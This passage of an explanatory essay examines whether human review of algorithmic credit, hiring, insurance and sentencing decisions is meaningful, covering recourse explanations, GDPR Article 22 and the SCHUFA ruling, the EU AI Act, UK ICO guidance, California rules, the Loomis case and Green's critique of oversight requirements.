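Ana owes $4,000 on cards with a combined limit of $5,000, or 80 percent of that limit. If she pays off $600, she will owe 68 percent, gain 15 points and qualify with 105. Ben can only wait, because he opened his first account 15 months ago and missed a payment six months ago. In nine months, his account will be two years old and he will reach 100, but that is too late if he needs the loan to buy a car for a job that starts next month.

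Both could receive accurate notices, but only Ana's contains a reason she can act on. Even she may not learn from it how much she needs to pay off. If she pays off $300, her balances will still be at 74 percent and the lender will refuse her again. An explanation of the kind the Court of Justice suggested would help, because it could show that she would have qualified with balances below 70 percent.

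This advice can still fail. If paying $600 leaves Ana short of money and she misses a payment, she loses 15 points and is back at 90. Recourse researchers therefore try to account for how one change affects other facts. The lender might also raise its cut-off to 110 while she is saving. Ji cites philosophers who argue that real recourse means being able to reverse such decisions across a range of circumstances, not just once.

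Recourse also takes the lender's standard as given, which is Ji's main objection. Ana can learn how to meet the standard, but she has no say in whether it should count how long she has lived at her address. A borrower who wants to change the standard needs a regulator, a legislature or a court.

### Changing behaviour for the score

Scores can also change what people do before anyone makes a decision. In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Jin and Vasserman studied a large American car insurer that offered possible discounts to drivers who let it monitor them for a short time. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did became about 30 percent safer while the insurer monitored them. This does not show that they kept driving more safely afterwards.

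Job applicants adapt too. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and played down their intuition and emotions, because they believed that AI gives more weight to analytical qualities. That may not be true of the system an employer uses.

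The drivers chose to take part and gained some influence over their premiums, and safer driving is worthwhile in itself. They would have less agency if refusing became so expensive that they had little choice, or if the device penalised reasonable behaviour, such as braking hard for a child in the road.

The applicants' behaviour is harder to see as a gain in agency, because they were guessing at what the assessor wanted. An applicant who hides her skill with people may lose a job that depends on it, and the employer may never learn that she had it. Telling applicants what the system assesses would let them respond to its real criteria, though it would also make those criteria easier to exploit. Ana faces a similar temptation, since she could raise her score without improving her finances by paying off $600 before applying and borrowing it again once she has the loan.

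### What people consider fair

In survey experiments, people tend to prefer human decisions when the task seems to need human judgement. Lee's *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018) found that participants considered algorithms about as fair as managers at mechanical tasks such as scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating employees.

*Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) asked participants to rate the fairness of hypothetical decisions. They thought an automated recommendation followed by a human decision was as fair as a decision made mainly by a person, and fairer than one made by an algorithm alone.

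Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was larger than that of telling them the algorithm was very biased against certain groups.

Survey opinions may not predict what people choose. Two-thirds of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they did not want to apply for a job through AI, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Yet most applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment in the Philippines chose the AI interviewer. The results are compatible because recruiters in the experiment still made the final decision.

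People in these surveys prefer decisions that combine human and algorithmic judgement, which gives employers and lenders a reason to keep a person involved. But respondents are reacting to a description of that person's role, and cannot see whether the reviewer has the time or authority to change anything. Cigna's patients may not have been able to tell either.

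## What the law counts as meaningful human review

Some laws apply only to decisions that software makes alone, so a company can avoid them by involving a person. European and British data protection law works this way, as do California's new privacy rules. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight even of tools that only give advice. Where the law permits a fully automated decision, people can often ask for a human to review it afterwards. All of these rules depend on telling real review from a formality, but most give little guidance on how to do that.

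### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

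The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add an employee who approves whatever the software produces. In 2018 guidance that Green quotes, European data protection regulators responded that oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) approached the problem differently in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the facts it used and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

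In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It went through three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include calculating a score.
- Automated processing alone must produce the decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
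- The decision must affect the person significantly. Here the Court relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

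The judgment does not describe what bank employees did, or whether anyone read the applications. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court took its account of the banks from the German court. The ruling is therefore not evidence of automation bias among loan officers, although Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* suggests that any people involved were following the scores in almost all credit decisions. Under the ruling, a decisive score still falls within Article 22 even if a bank employee signs off on the decision.

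A high refusal rate is also an imperfect sign of how much a lender relies on the score. Suppose a lender refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If staff would have refused 90 of them without the score, because of low incomes or recent missed payments, the score changed 7 decisions, but if they would have refused only 40, it changed 57. A lender could measure its reliance by hiding the score from staff in a random sample of applications.

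The Court's test concerns how much a score influences decisions, not how good those decisions are, so a score that staff often override may fall outside it even if most of the overrides are mistakes.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 to let a company automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a person could make it. The EU had not adopted the change by May 2026.

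### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including screening job applicants, scoring consumers for credit and pricing life and health insurance. Article 14 requires developers to design systems for these uses so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has delayed these duties, which will now apply to the listed uses from December 2027.

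Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that only advise, so an employer cannot avoid it by having a recruiter make the final choice. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which it calls automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. In Kupfer's experiment at Graz, participants warned about errors checked some material more closely but did not make detectably better choices. In Wilson's hiring experiment, people who rated the advice as poor still followed it. An employer could train recruiters about automation bias and record their attendance without knowing whether they now rejected more of the tool's errors.

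Article 14 mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a tool's advice even when it is good. Yet the professionals in the European Commission's own experiment would mostly have earned more by following their tool. Overseers who learn only to distrust a tool may reject more of its good advice.

National rules may also leave gaps. Italy's decree of October 2026 exempts recruitment, where scores often determine the outcome of an application before anyone has read it.

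### What British employers thought they were doing

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection reforms took effect in February 2026, companies no longer need consent, a contract or legal authority for most fully automated decisions. *Key findings*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, explains that those restrictions now apply only to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. In return, companies must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

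These safeguards apply to solely automated decisions, which the Act defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In principle, token approval by a person no longer exempts a decision from the safeguards, but the Act leaves regulators and courts to decide what counts as "meaningful".

Under the test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a reviewer must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate does not count. The managers and specialists who configure a model do not count either, because they configure it long before it assesses any particular applicant.

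The ICO applied this test to real hiring processes in *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), which draws on evidence from more than 30 employers. Most of them believed that their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without recognising it, and had therefore not put the required safeguards in place.

In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and rejects the red ones after a glance. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time. A green candidate in the same competition may receive a proper review.

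This is a better way to examine human involvement than asking who made the final choice, because it includes a separate check of how unsuccessful people were treated. In the earlier example, where a filter rejected 40 of the 100 best applicants, a recruiter's careful review at the end of the process would not make up for the lack of review at the start.

The findings are limited because the employers volunteered, the ICO does not say how many of them failed the test, and it did not study what happened to candidates. The ICO describes the exercise as engagement, not an audit. Volunteers may be more careful than other employers, so practice overall may be worse than the findings suggest, but the report cannot show this.

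Employers now have to choose between reviewing every candidate properly and accepting that the decision is automated. Cost will push many towards automation. The ICO gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 posts. At five minutes each, reviewing all of them would take 833 hours, or about 22 weeks of full-time work. If the company let software decide and 2 percent of the 9,900 rejected applicants asked for human review, the reviews would take less than 17 hours. The law would mainly protect applicants who know about the right to review and use it, and many may see little point in asking once the post has been filled.

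Some automatic rejections fall outside the rules. Many employers first ask applicants a yes-or-no question, such as whether they have the right to work in the UK. The ICO does not consider the result a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anyone. This makes sense for the right to work, but an employer can also use such a question to demand a qualification that the job doesn't need.

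The same approach could bring much insurance pricing within the rules. The ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) describes an insurer that analyses drivers' social media posts, classifies the drivers as safe or unsafe, and bases their premiums on the result. This is an automated decision unless a person is meaningfully involved. By the regulator's reasoning about design, an actuary's careful work on the formula would not count as meaningful involvement.

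The guidance was still a draft when the consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the regulator promised a final version for the summer and that a statutory code of practice is not expected to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take that code into account. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". This suggests the final version had not appeared, though the phrase might refer only to the code.

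### American rules and the Loomis case

California's privacy regulations come closest to a checklist for human review. From January 2027, they will apply to companies that use automated technology for significant decisions, including decisions on jobs and loans. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. A company whose reviewers meet all three conditions falls outside the rules on automated decisions.

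A reviewer who signed refusals without opening the file, as former Cigna doctors described, would fail the second requirement. But the list sets no minimum review time and does not address pressure from managers, so a recruiter could formally satisfy it while working to a target that leaves thirty seconds per applicant. A separate California measure, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal.

Colorado's position is less settled. The rules under its law, SB 26-189, are still in draft, and a court order limits enforcement.

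The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as they used their own discretion. It required each score to come with a written list of concerns about the tool, and said scores could inform a sentence but not determine certain parts of it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

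Green argues that this reasoning contradicts itself. A score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no point in giving judges a score that may only support the sentence they would have chosen anyway.

The contradiction is slightly less complete than Green suggests, because a score can be one consideration among several and change the outcome of a close case without determining every outcome by itself. The greater difficulty is that nobody can check whether a judge has followed the rule. Judges rarely know for certain what they would have done without a score they have already seen, and a defendant cannot prove that the sentence would have been different. In Kentucky and Wisconsin, researchers could measure the influence of advice only by comparing hundreds or thousands of cases, whereas an appeal court considers one case at a time.

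### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green criticises *Loomis* as part of a wider survey of 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms used by governments. They are 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare.

Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, as the court did in *Loomis*. The other seven require human involvement to be meaningful. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

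Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover most of the controversial public systems, which already have a person formally in charge. Discretion often makes decisions worse, because people tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases. Explanations have not reliably helped reviewers spot errors. The score may influence even a reviewer who considers the whole file. Green cites experiments in which seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, such as how much punishment a person deserves.

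The second objection is that if oversight does not work, requiring it makes a flawed tool look safe and shifts the blame to the most junior person involved. One of Green's examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition system picked out the wrong man. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigating officers. But the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

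Later research supports a narrower version of the first objection. Nine in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm, as Green would expect, but the other tenth did better and kept doing so. Suppliers who could adjust a credit model reduced risk when dealing with small private firms that had little public information. Green himself mentions the child-welfare workers who caught many of their software's mistakes. People can do the task in some conditions, but the policies he surveyed rarely require anyone to check whether those conditions exist.

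There is less evidence for the second objection, that oversight requirements lead governments to adopt worse tools. Green shows that courts, agencies and vendors point to human oversight when they defend a tool. To show that the requirements affect which tools governments adopt, researchers would have to compare similar governments with and without such requirements.

### Approving the tool before anyone uses it

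Green would keep human reviewers but make an agency prove that its tool and its reviewers work before it uses either. He thinks some uses should be banned outright. For the rest, the agency should consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if independent tests show that it is accurate and fair for the task, and if its code, training data and development are open to inspection.

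| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Sentencing should remain a human judgement, because a judge has to weigh blame as well as risk. A secret tool such as COMPAS would then have no place in it. A published tool could be used, but only if research showed that judges sentenced better with it.

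The agency would test how people work with the tool, first with members of the public, then with the officials who would use it. It would report the results in a written justification, which the public or its elected representatives would have to approve before the agency could adopt the tool. Green models this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any new surveillance technology and get the city council's approval. After adoption, the agency would keep records of overrides and check them for racial differences.

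Green's proposal would put responsibility on the people who choose the tool, who have more control over its errors than a clerk does. It would also expose weak evidence early. But laboratory tests could mislead an agency. Members of the public largely copied biased hiring advice, while European professionals followed their tools only loosely. In Kentucky, judges may have followed the state's recommendation because doing so protected them from blame, which a laboratory test would probably have missed.

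Public approval can become a formality too. A city council with a long agenda and no statistician may approve a technical report without examining it closely, just as a tired reviewer may approve a score. The proposal also suits government agencies better than private companies, since voters don't normally decide whether an employer can use a CV filter. For companies, a regulator could decide instead, as American insurance regulators already do when they examine rating formulas.

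Nor can approval in advance meet Binns's demand that someone assess each case on its own merits.

### The legal criteria against the evidence

The laws and guidance call for much the same qualities in a reviewer. The table compares these qualities with the research described earlier and with what an auditor could realistically examine.

| Criterion | Does it improve decisions? | What an auditor can check |
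|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Not by itself | Written powers, and what happens to staff who use them |
| Information | Yes, if the tool lacks it | Which documents the reviewer opened |
| Time | Little direct evidence | Time spent on each case |
| Competence | Yes, if the reviewer is better at the task than the tool | Accuracy on past cases with known outcomes |
| Independence | Indirect evidence only | Targets, bonuses, discipline and reversals by supervisors |

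Almost every legal test includes the reviewer's authority to override the score, and a reviewer without it cannot change a decision. But bail judges have ample authority, and most of those in the mid-Atlantic study used it badly. An auditor should also look beyond the job description for limits on using that authority. Virginia's pretrial officers may override their tool, but state guidelines discourage them from doing so in more than 15 percent of cases. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the British regulator's view that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for an override.

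The evidence most strongly supports requiring that reviewers have information, but the law often requires the wrong kind. Many rules focus on whether the reviewer understands the tool. Studies in which people improved on an algorithm suggest that it matters more whether the reviewer has information about the case that the algorithm lacked. A lender could meet a transparency rule by showing staff every weight in the model, but staff who saw only the data the model had used would still have nothing to add. An auditor can check whether reviewers opened documents containing other information or contacted the applicant.

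Review time is the easiest criterion to audit. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim rules out a medical review of each file, but deciding how much time is enough is much harder. Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing designs, including one that made people wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced deference to wrong advice but did not improve overall accuracy. A minimum review time would catch the worst cases, but staff could meet it by leaving each file open until the time had passed.

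The law usually judges competence by training or professional qualifications. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest a stricter standard, since people tended to improve on an AI only when they were better at the task than it was. Years of experience may not be enough, since they did not predict which bail judges would beat the algorithm. An employer or court could test reviewers on old cases with known results and check whether more than half of their overrides are right. No law discussed here requires this test.

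Independence can mean freedom from pressure by managers or from the influence of the score. The evidence of pressure by managers, such as the ICE supervisors and the Robodebt targets, is only suggestive. Records that would reveal such pressure exist, and a court has ordered UnitedHealth to disclose some of them. Independence from the score is easier to arrange, by having reviewers decide before they see it, but this has not clearly improved accuracy.

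According to Data Protection Report, the British regulator wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the tool and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is essential because even a perfect reviewer will agree 95 percent of the time with a tool that is right 95 percent of the time. Green adds that an agency whose tool needs frequent overrides should improve the tool or stop using it.

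An organisation would get better evidence of whether reviewers assess scores by deliberately altering some of them, much as airports test screeners with planted items. If reviewers accept the altered scores as readily as correct ones, they are probably not assessing the scores, whatever their authority or training.
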